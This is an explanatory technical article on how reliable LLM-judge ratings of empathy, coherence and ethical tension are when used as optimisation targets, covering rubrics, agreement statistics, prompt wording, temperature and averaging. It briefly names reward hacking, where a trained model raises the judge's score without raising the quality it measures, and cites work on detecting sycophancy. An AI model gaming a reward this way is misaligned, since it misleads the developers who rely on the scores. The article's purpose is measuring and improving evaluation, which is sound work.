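# Using language-model ratings of empathy, coherence and ethical tension as optimisation targets: how reliable the scores are

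## How a judge's score becomes part of an objective function

A large language model can rate text for almost any quality that someone can describe in words. A model prompted to score a text, or to compare two texts, is called an LLM judge. Researchers adopted judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and at first they mostly wanted to know which chatbot people would prefer. Some programs now also use the ratings to select the highest-rated reply, and some training runs adjust a model to raise the ratings of its outputs. In both cases, the rating is part of an objective function, the quantity that an optimiser tries to maximise or minimise.

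Developers may want to raise or lower empathy, coherence and ethical tension in this way. An empathetic reply recognises what the reader feels and responds to it. The sentences of a coherent text fit together, both as language and as argument. Ethical tension is how much the moral considerations in a text conflict, as when comforting one person means leaving another in danger. An optimiser acts only on the judge's score, so its effect on each quality depends on how closely the score tracks that quality.

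### From a prompt to a number

The empathy judge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) follows the usual steps. The judge is GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. A system prompt (a standing instruction) requires it to answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read. A script then inserts the user's message and a counselling reply into a template. The template also contains the rubric, which gives the criteria the judge must apply and a scale from 1 to 5 with written anchors. The script extracts the number from GPT-4o's answer as the empathy score.

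Rubrics vary a good deal. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a compassion scale from 0 to 100 in five bands, with 0–20 for dismissive or cold replies and 81–100 for exceptional empathy. The same judge model rates coherence using a separate prompt that covers only fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance, so a cruel reply can still get a high coherence score.

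There is also more than one way to read off the number. Most scripts take the figure that the judge writes. A language model, however, produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and those probabilities carry information that the written figure loses. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses them, on a scale from 0 to 100, to form a weighted average:

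score = Σ i · P(i), for i from 0 to 100

If the judge puts 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40", the score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. Taking only the most likely answer would give 30. The weighted score helps an optimiser because it may differ between two replies whose most likely score is 30.

However the script extracts the score, the result is a function that takes a message x and a reply y and returns one number. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) writes this as r(x, y) = LM(x, y), a scalar reward that comes directly from the language model. The judge may have written a paragraph of careful reasoning first, but that reasoning does not reach an optimiser that receives only r.

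### Scoring one text or comparing two

Pointwise scoring gives each text its own number. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established both methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They then compared the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students.

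Language models became accepted as judges because of how often GPT-4 agreed with humans. Leaving out ties, its pairwise verdicts matched the human ones 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random guessing. GPT-4 did nearly as well when it graded each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10 and a script compared the grades.

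Agreement between GPT-4 and the human voters rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. The lower figure matters more for optimisation than the headline figure. Optimisation mostly involves comparing replies of similar quality, since they often come from the same model and answer the same message.

In pairwise judging, the verdict can depend on the order in which the judge sees the answers. Zheng and colleagues showed judge models two very similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 24%. They therefore asked twice, once in each order, and counted a contradiction as a tie. This doubles the number of calls to the judge, which already grows quickly with the number of candidates. Sixteen candidate replies make 120 pairs and so need 240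 calls, where pointwise scoring needs 16. Comparisons are probably steadier, however, as Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when someone changes the judge model.

These models are long out of date, and harder tests soon followed. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, GPT-4o with a well-known pairwise prompt scored about 57%. The method's form has changed much less. In a pointwise template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge still reasons step by step and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10.

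An objective function usually needs pointwise scores, because a weighted sum or a threshold requires a number and a comparison only identifies a winner. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes this point about applications that require calibrated absolute judgments, such as reward modelling. The MT-Bench agreement figures don't show whether a judge's scores are calibrated, because they record only which of two answers was preferred.

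### Four uses of a score

In the simplest use, called best-of-n selection, a model writes several candidate replies to one message and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, and the model does not change. The policy is the model whose outputs a system selects or revises, or which the system trains.

A score can also prompt a revision. The system returns the reply to the policy with its score, and often the judge's written explanation, and requests a better version. This may repeat until the score reaches a certain level or stops rising. The judge's explanation can shape the revision as well as the score, and each round gives the policy another chance to learn what the judge scores highly.

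In training, the score is used as a reward. The policy generates replies, the judge scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. Over thousands of steps, this optimises the score much harder than picking from a short list does, and it can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

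Finally, a score can trigger an action when it crosses a threshold. *COMPASS* (Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts a request to an AI agent through four judges, for digital sovereignty, carbon use, legal compliance and ethics. The judges all run on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The sovereignty prompt, which the paper prints as its example, asks for a score between 0 and 1 with a short explanation. It defines five levels, 0.25 apart, and encourages values in between, such as 0.53. The system issues a final action only if all four scores clear their critical thresholds. Dessureault and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear what a score of 0.53 means. This is a serious problem for a threshold, which depends on the score's absolute value, but less so for best-of-n selection, which only compares candidates with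 each other.

### An early objective: the 2021 therapy coach

Developers were maximising empathy scores before prompted judges became common. *An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy* (Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, a chatbot that guides people through a self-administered psychotherapy. The patient plays both an adult and a child, and the adult learns to comfort the child.

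The coach follows a fixed flowchart, and what it optimises is the wording at each step. Crowd workers had written 2,143 empathetic versions of 45 base utterances. The researchers split these into sentences and recombined them, which gave a pool of 94,993 possible utterances for the coach's main persona. At each step the program draws 15 candidates u at random and picks the one with the highest value of

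R(u) = 1 · E(u) + 0.75 · F(u) + 2 · D(u)

where E is empathy, F fluency and D novelty, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The empathy score comes from T5, an older language model from Google, which the researchers trained to sort utterances into three levels (not empathetic, empathetic to some degree, strongly empathetic). It is thus a trained classifier and differs from a prompted judge, though it fills the same place in the formula. It matched the human labels on about 80% of test items. Fluency depends on how predictable the utterance is to another language model, GPT-2, with a penalty for repeated words. Novelty measures how little the utterance overlaps with up to 50 of the coach's earlier ones.

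Alazraki and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error and report only that they gave reasonable results. A one-step drop in empathy lowers the score by 0.5 points, and a 0.25 rise in novelty offsets it. The coach will therefore choose a less empathetic response whenever it is sufficiently more novel. That may be the right trade-off for a program people use day after day, but it is set by two weights and would be hard to notice from the transcripts.

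Of the 16 volunteers who completed the trial questionnaire, about seven in eight agreed or strongly agreed that the main persona displayed empathy, compared with only 20% for an earlier, purely rule-based version. The two versions differed in several ways and were tested in separate trials, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the objective. One of the two clinicians who tried the coach disagreed that it displayed empathy.

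The design also limited the damage that a badly mistaken empathy score could do, a safeguard most later systems lack. The program chose among only 15 candidates at a time, each made up of sentences that people had written and the researchers had reviewed. When the candidates can be anything a language model can write, the score has to be reliable over a much larger range of texts.

### The three-term objective and a running example

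For empathy, coherence and ethical tension, the corresponding formula is

J = wE·E + wC·C − wT·T

E, C and T are a judge's scores for one reply to one message, and the three weights are positive numbers that someone must choose. The minus sign makes the optimiser push ethical tension down while it pushes the other two up. Because the terms are added together, a gain in one can offset a loss in another.

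In an invented case, a woman writes that her 81-year-old father got lost driving home again last week. He made her promise to tell nobody, because without the car he would be stuck in the house. She lies awake thinking about it.

The *warm reply* says that this sounds exhausting and that she clearly loves her father. It says that she gave him her word, that keeping it protects his dignity, and that she should be gentle with herself tonight. The *blunt reply* says that he is a danger to other people on the road, that she must take his keys today and report him to the licensing authority, and that her promise does not excuse her.

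Both replies are easy to follow. The warm one meets her distress and leaves strangers at risk. The blunt one deals with the risk as if she had no feelings about it. Suppose that human raters, on scales from 1 to 5, would score the replies like this:

| | Empathy (E) | Coherence (C) | Ethical tension (T) | J with all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Blunt reply | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

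The warm reply and the blunt reply score equally under the objective. Any extra weight on empathy would favour the warm reply, and any extra weight on ethical tension the blunt one.

The low tension score for the blunt reply is debatable. The conflict between the promise and the danger is part of the woman's situation, and no reply can remove it. A judge might score the tension in her situation, the tension that the reply acknowledges, or the harm that would follow from taking its advice. If the judge scores acknowledged tension, a reply that ignored the conflict entirely could get the lowest score. The symbol T doesn't show which of the three is being scored, so the rubric has to specify it.

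Real systems face the same trade-off. *EthicMind* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who has witnessed an overdose and describes feeling numb and morally conflicted. Cosmo-3B, a chatbot trained to give socially responsible replies, answered that it is wrong to keep quiet and let others suffer. In the paper's tests on 298 dialogues, with GPT-4o as the judge, a model specialised for emotional conversation scored 6.86 for empathy and 6.32 for ethical guidance. Llama-2-7b-chat, a general model from Meta, scored 6.52 and 7.24. Ethical guidance is a different quality from ethical tension, but the figures suggest that the weight given to each score would determine which model ranks higher, much as it does for the replies to the woman.

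### Reliability, validity and measures of agreement

A score can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how far scores agree across repeated runs, wordings or raters, and validity is how far a score measures the quality it is named after. A program that counted sympathetic phrases would be perfectly reliable, and it would give the warm reply the same high mark every time. But that mark might not measure empathy, since someone who knows dementia care might find the reply hollow.

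The usual evidence for validity is agreement with human raters, but this evidence is only as good as the raters, who disagree among themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites one in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Both figures describe the same judge and differ only in how they define the right answer.

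Studies report agreement using several statistics that measure different things. *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r divides their covariance by the product of their standard deviations, and Spearman's version does the same with ranks. Adding a constant to every score in one set changes neither. In the studies that Li and colleagues compared, correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and open-ended counselling was among the tasks with lower correlations.

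A judge's scores can correlate with reply quality over a whole dataset even if the judge cannot tell apart the replies to any one prompt, because some prompts are easier to answer well than others and the scores may reflect only that. *Within-prompt correlation* removes this effect by comparing only replies to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.47 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 for 5,000 prompts with four replies each. Choosing replies by the judge's score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

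Raw agreement has a different weakness, which is luck. If most replies deserve a 4, two raters who both write 4 without reading will agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this with (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). One study in the healthcare review had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 0.51. *Weighted kappa* adapts the idea to ordered scales, so that a 1 against a 5 counts as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5:

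weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

A common choice is to count each disagreement as the squared distance between the two scores. The chance level is the disagreement that results from pairing the first rater's scores at random with the second's. *Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form but draws its random pairs from the pooled scores of all raters, so it works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings.

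The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the rated items. For n replies and k raters, an analysis of variance splits the variation into a mean square for replies (MSR), a mean square for raters (MSC) and a residual (MSE). Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, report two forms for judges of mental-health replies:

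consistency: ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)·MSE)

absolute agreement: ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)·MSE + k·(MSC − MSE)/n)

The extra term in the second denominator grows when one rater consistently scores higher than another. Constant offsets like this count as error in the absolute form but not in the consistency form. *Leniency* measures the offset directly, as the judge's average score minus the human average on the same items.

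### A judge that gives 0.8 too much

Suppose people give five replies average empathy scores of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and a judge scores each reply exactly 0.8 higher. With two raters and five replies, MSR is 1.25, MSC is 1.6 and MSE is 0. The consistency ICC is 1.25 / 1.25 = 1. The absolute ICC is 1.25 / (1.25 + 2 × 1.6 / 5) = 1.25 / 1.89, or about 0.66.

The size of that drop depends on how much the replies differ. If people had scored them 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, the same offset would swamp the differences between them:

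| Statistic | Human scores from 2.0 to 4.0 | Human scores from 2.8 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.56 | −0.60 |

The negative alpha is correct. In the right-hand column, the two scores for the same reply differ more, on average, than two scores drawn at random from the pool.

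Badawi and colleagues found this pattern when they had three experts with psychiatric training and GPT-4o rate replies to 1,000 mental-health conversations. On empathy, GPT-4o's average was 0.817 points higher than the experts' on a scale of 1 to 5. The consistency ICC, which ignores a constant offset, was 0.835, while the absolute ICC, which counts it, was 0.288. Most of the models that wrote the replies had human averages between 3.6 and 4.4, so the offset was about as large as the spread among them. Because these ICCs compare each model's average over all the conversations, which smooths out a lot of noise, they do not establish that GPT-4o would rank five single replies to one message as the experts would.

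A constant offset does not affect ranking. The judge in the worked example picks the same best reply as people do, and in the three-term objective its offset adds 0.8·wE to every candidate's J, so their order stays the same. But an offset that averages 0.8 may not be constant. A judge that must answer in whole numbers can produce that average by scoring four replies out of five one point too high and the fifth correctly, which may well reorder them. The offset between two judges can also vary with the system being scored. When Deng and colleagues scored the same systems with GPT-4o and a Claude model, GPT-4o's empathy score was 0.84 points higher for Cosmo-3B and 1.13 points higher for Llama-2-7b-chat.

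Even a constant offset in the judge's scores causes errors when a threshold is applied. Suppose a support service automatically sends any reply with an empathy score of at least 4. In the first example, one reply passes on the human scores, but two pass on the judge's scores, including one that people rated 3.5. Raising the threshold to 4.8 fixes this, provided that someone has measured the judge's leniency and it stays constant.

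The problem is worse at the top of the scale, because no adjustment can recover the differences lost there. The judge cannot give more than 5, so every reply that people would rate 4.2 or higher gets the same score. Successful optimisation will push replies into this range, where a reply people would rate 4.9 scores no better than one they would rate 4.2. GPT-4o's average empathy score in the mental-health data was already 4.775.

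The ceiling can also change the balance between the terms of J. With people's scores, the warm reply and the blunt reply both had a J of 5. A judge that overrates empathy by 0.8 and scores everything else accurately raises the blunt reply's empathy from 2 to 2.8, but the warm reply's empathy stays at 5, the top of the scale. The blunt reply's J is now 0.8 higher than the warm reply's, although the judge still rates it as much less empathetic.

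## Writing the scoring prompt and testing whether the scores repeat

Anyone setting up a judge has to decide whether it should give one overall score or several, how many levels the scale needs, how fully to describe them, and whether the judge should reason before it scores. They also have to choose how many times to run it and at what temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested several of these choices by removing one part of a scoring prompt at a time.

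The full prompt contained criteria for the task, a description of each level from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. The replies came from BiGGen-Bench, a collection of nine kinds of task, including reasoning and instruction following, with criteria written by people. GPT-4o scored each reply five times with some randomness and once at temperature zero. The table shows how well its scores correlated with human scores.

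| What the prompt contained | One run at temperature zero | Mean of five runs | Mean of five runs, no reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.664 |
| Criteria only | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.571 | 0.591 | 0.570 |
| Neither | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.422 |

The content of the prompt made the largest difference, and the criteria mattered more than the reference answer. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, did slightly worse with the full prompt and lost even more when both parts were removed, falling from 0.641 to 0.346. Reference answers are awkward for empathy and ethical tension, so it helps that the criteria matter more. A reference answer for the woman whose father got lost would have to take a position on whether she should report him, and the judge might then mark down any reply that took a different position.

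### One overall score or several criteria

Hand-written criteria help, but carelessly generated ones can make a judge less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write a list of yes/no criteria for each prompt. The judge checked both replies against each criterion and preferred the reply with the higher weighted total. On 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the better reply 55.6% of the time without criteria and 42.9% of the time, worse than chance, with criteria written from the prompt alone. Accuracy also fell, from 67.1% to 55.2%, on 10,200 human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

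Accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 66.8% when the model was given eight sample replies before writing the criteria. Shen and colleagues then refined the criteria. Whenever more than two of the sample replies met a criterion, the model split it into narrower ones. It also dropped criteria that repeated others or favoured a weak model's replies over a strong model's. The average list grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and accuracy reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences.

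Their theory helps to explain why a rubric can be worse than nothing. Under some assumptions about the errors, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

exp(−½ · (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

where w holds the weights of the criteria, μ is how strongly each one points to the better reply on average, and Σ is the covariance of their errors. The larger the fraction, the safer the verdict. A second criterion that is as good as the first and makes independent errors doubles the fraction. An exact duplicate leaves it unchanged, since signal and error grow together, and a criterion that tends to point to the worse reply shrinks the top.

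A longer rubric is not necessarily better. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that most rubrics in an existing generated set had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few criteria at random and retrained a reward model, its accuracy of 95.65% changed by no more than 0.42 percentage points.

The evidence supports using several observable criteria, provided that someone has tested them on real replies. For the woman's message, "names what she is feeling" distinguishes the warm reply from the blunt one, while "is written in clear English" gives both a point. Most of this evidence concerns reasoning, code and general preference, and none of it tests empathy directly. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging how AI agents use software tools, a separate rubric for each metric also beat free-form instructions, by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points when the judge was given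 the correct answer.

### The scale and its descriptions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six models to rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The absolute ICC between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied between datasets. Raters could use decimals on every scale, so the results are evidence about the range of a scale but don't settle how many distinct levels it should have.

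Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores across the three scales. The scores matched well for toxicity and moral choices, but much less well for open-ended quality. A developer who changes an empathy judge's scale from 0–5 to 0–100 therefore can't assume that a 4 on the old scale equals an 80 on the new one, and should check the judge's scores against human ratings again.

Yamauchi and colleagues got their highest correlation with human scores when they described only levels 1 and 5, though describing all five levels did almost as well. Describing only two levels is also easier, because it is hard to write five distinct descriptions of empathy. However, a service that sends replies scoring 4 or more should still describe level 4, because its threshold depends on what a 4 means.

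### Reasoning before the score

With the full prompt, reasoning before scoring barely changed GPT-4o's correlation, which was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without. When the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 and made repeated scores more consistent. *AgentJudgeBench* also found little effect for QwQ-32B, a model built to reason at length. Turning its reasoning on or off changed its agreement with the correct judgments by 0.11 percentage points on average, and by no more than 0.3 points in any of 24 comparisons.

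So reasoning seems to make up for a vague rubric but to add little to a good one. Someone who only needs a number would probably do better to spend the money on repeated runs. Written reasoning is still useful when a system returns it to the policy for revision, or when a developer wants to know why a score looks odd.

### Temperature, and one run or several

Temperature has a large effect on whether scores repeat. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises tests from 2024 and 2025 in which verdicts were identical more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The mean scores ranked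 the replies equally well at all three temperatures, correlating at about 0.88 with the true order. But the replies came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, which makes ranking easy.

Close comparisons are harder to judge consistently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good replies 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. About a third of the pairs never produced a dissenting verdict, but for 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts dissented. Because the order of the replies varied at random, some of this disagreement may be position bias. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

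The mean of five random runs tracked human scores better than scoring at temperature zero in every row of the table above. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that an average can reflect uncertainty. For example, if a judge's scores are split evenly between 4 and 5, the average is about 4.5. A probability-weighted score has the same advantage. The mean also did better than the median or the most common score. This evidence favours sampling and averaging when the budget allows several runs, but it doesn't show that a higher temperature helps with a single run. Agreement in *AgentJudgeBench* changed by at most 0.6 points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

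### Rewording the rubric

A judge can give the same scores every time it runs on one prompt and still give different scores when someone rewords the instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the two effects by sending each of 880 items to 25 judges four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. They subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between different wordings. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero.

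Rewording the prompt reduced consistency most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The share of identical scores fell by 18.1 percentage points on average, ranging from 6 to 33 points across judges. It fell by 5.7 points for judgments of whether a statement was true and by less for choices between two texts. Much of the gap comes from the scale, because five levels leave more room for small shifts than two. Most changes were of one point on the scale, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence scores into high (4 or 5) and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 percentage points.

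The study excluded cases in which a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts. When a judge's answers already vary that much, rewording the prompt can reduce agreement only a little further, so a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. In one case, self-agreement was only 63% even at temperature zero.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared five wordings of each judge prompt across 12 datasets and five models. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. When the prompt stayed the same and the models ran with almost no randomness, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, the paper's results by task average 0.40, but its text gives 0.24. Ten people given the same set of wordings reached 0.80.

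Yet the wording hardly affected the overall correlation with human scores. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording beat the default by at most 0.02. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes something similar: leaving the list of valid scores out of a prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, while agreement with human scores stayed much the same. A developer who checks only the overall correlation would miss these changes, and an optimiser that chooses between individual replies would be affected by them. (Moral ratings have wording problems of their own, which come up with ethical tension.)

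There is less evidence on reordering the criteria. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a rubric with reordered items as a new instrument that needs its own reliability test. That is a sensible rule until someone has measured how reordering affects the scores of the judge in question.

### A test with 1,000 calls

A developer can measure how both chance and the rubric's wording affect the scores in one test by taking 50 replies, writing four paraphrases of the rubric and running the judge five times on every combination. Ideally, the set would contain five replies to each of ten messages, since an optimiser mostly compares replies to the same message. The judge should run at the temperature the finished system will use.

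The paraphrases must keep the same criteria and scale, but one can list the criteria in a different order. Someone should check that all four call for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made judges look less stable than they were.

The analysis treats each score as a sum:

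score = overall mean + reply + wording + (reply × wording) + chance

The reply term is the difference between replies that remains after averaging over wordings and runs. The wording term measures how a paraphrase shifts scores overall, for example by making the judge stricter with every reply. The reply × wording term measures how much a paraphrase affects some replies more than others, as when replacing "understanding" with "warmth" raises the warm reply's score but not the blunt one's. The chance term is the variation between runs of an identical prompt.

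An analysis of variance, available in any statistics package, gives a mean square for each term. With invented results, the variances work out as follows:

| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 9.0 | (9.0 − 1.0) / 20 | 0.40 |
| Wording | 13.5 | (13.5 − 1.0) / 250 | 0.05 |
| Reply × wording | 1.0 | (1.0 − 0.5) / 5 | 0.10 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Each divisor is the number of scores in the average: 20 for a reply, 250 for a wording and 5 for a reply under one wording. If a calculation gives a negative variance, it is usually treated as zero. The wording figure is rough because it comes from only four paraphrases.

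The wording variance of 0.05 reflects shifts that apply equally to every reply, so it affects thresholds but not best-of-n selection, as long as every candidate gets the same prompt. The last two terms can change the order of the replies. Here they add up to 0.60, more than the variance between the replies themselves, so a single score would be a poor basis for choosing. The developer can measure how well the judge separates replies to the same message by splitting the variance within each message, with 25 instead of 250 as the wording divisor, and averaging the ten results.

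### What averaging removes

Run-to-run reliability is the share of the variance that would reappear if the same prompt ran again. For a single wording in the example, that is (0.40 + 0.10) / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50) = 0.5. If the chance errors of different runs are independent, averaging k runs divides their variance by k and leaves everything else alone. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

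reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one run. For r = 0.5 and four runs, the result is 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The variances agree: chance falls from 0.50 to 0.125, and 0.50 / 0.625 is 0.8. Further gains become expensive, as it takes nine runs to reach 0.9 and 19 to reach 0.95.

That 0.8 is how closely the average would match another four-run average from the same prompt. The effects of the particular wording are in both averages, so the formula counts them as reliable. If the developer wants scores that would hold up under a different paraphrase, the reply × wording variance has to count as error too:

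| How the runs are used | Reliability across wordings |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50) = 0.40 |
| Four runs with one wording | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.125) = 0.64 |
| One run with each of four wordings | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.025 + 0.125) = 0.73 |
| Unlimited runs with one wording | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80 |

Four calls are therefore more useful if each uses a different wording. Subasic and colleagues found that averaging over wordings improved reliability more than averaging over models, but they did not compare it with running one prompt the same number of times. On all three datasets with human ratings, scores correlated best with the human ratings when the comparison included only items on which more than half of the wordings produced the same score, although on one dataset this beat the plain average by only 0.01. An optimiser can't always drop items this way, because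 it would have no score for those replies.

Averaging over more runs or paraphrases doesn't remove an error that occurs in all of them. Suppose the judge adds half a point whenever a reply contains "that sounds exhausting". The warm reply gets the extra half point in all 20 of its scores, so its average is also half a point too high. The variance test counts this error as a real difference between replies. Averaging over different judge models can reduce errors specific to one model, but not errors they share.

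These stable errors can be large. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score replies three times each and compared the scores with ratings from nine people. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies, yet its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its score for 92.3% of the replies and had a correlation of 0.340.

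The GPT-4o results from Yamauchi and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much averaging can help. With the full prompt, the five runs had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.908. If we use that value as r, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.98 for the five-run mean. Random error in a set of scores multiplies its correlation with another set by the square root of its reliability, so an unlimited number of runs would raise the correlation with human scores from 0.666 to only about 0.67. The rest of the gap between that correlation and 1 must come from GPT-4o's stable errors and from disagreement among the human raters.

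### Screening judges before people see them

Finding stable errors requires human ratings, which are expensive, so it makes sense to discard bad judges first. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five judges scored 1,200 replies from versions of two small coaching models on seven metrics, including correctness, completeness and safety. Three judges were open models that can run on a university's own computers, and two were commercial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

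After defining the metrics, DeShong and colleagues audited the raw scores. They found that 8% of the scores from one open judge, Qwen3.8-27B, were not on the scale. In four of the six sets of replies, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every reply full marks for following instructions, so that score can't be used to choose between them. Some replies had run on into repeated or unrelated text until they hit a length limit, so no expert was needed to check whether the judges scored them sensibly. Four judges marked these replies down heavily for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B gave them an average of 0.98 out of 1, against 0.99 for the other replies.

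They then checked whether each open judge agreed with the two commercial judges about as well as those two agreed with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B passed on six of the seven metrics and Granite-4.2-30B on one. This standard is low, since the rank correlation between the two commercial judges was only 0.34 for safety and 0.58 for correctness. A judge also passed whenever the data were too imprecise to show a difference, so a small sample makes passing easier.

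The next checks tested whether judges favoured their own model family and whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. No judge met the criterion for favouritism. On correctness, the five judges' averages for one coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but each judge's averages for the two coaches differed by at most 0.04. The panel's scores could not establish that either coach was better.

Each judge scored each reply only once, so the procedure needs the variance test alongside it. It also can't show that any judge is right. The sixth and last stage, in which dental hygiene experts grade replies without seeing the judges' scores, has not happened yet. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 replies for invented claims that none of the other four judges had flagged. These may be errors that the others missed or false alarms, and it will take an expert to tell which.

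## How reliable empathy scores are

Some studies find that a language model's empathy ratings match experts' ratings about as closely as the experts' ratings match each other, while others find almost no agreement. The results differ partly because researchers mean different things by "empathy" and ask different people to rate it.

### Trait, behaviour and experience

Empathy can mean a trait, a behaviour or an experience. The trait is a person's general tendency to understand and share what others feel, which psychologists often measure with self-report questionnaires. The behaviour is what someone says or writes to show understanding, such as naming a feeling or asking about it. The experience is the recipient's feeling of being understood. A judge reads only text, so it can score only the behaviour, although a developer who tries to raise empathy scores presumably cares about the recipient's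 experience.

Different measures of empathy can give different results. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a language model that played someone with a personal or workplace trouble, such as a lost job, and a judge scored their messages on six behaviours. Participants' ratings of their own general empathy were unrelated to how empathetically they wrote. *Are You Really Empathic?* (2025) did find a link with general empathy, but it used ratings from the speakers whom participants listened to. Those ratings tracked the listeners' general empathy more consistently than their empathy at the time.

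The recipient's experience also depends on facts outside the text. In research that Kumar and colleagues cite, most people felt less heard once they learned that a supportive message came from an AI. A judge given only the message would score it the same whether or not the recipient knew that.

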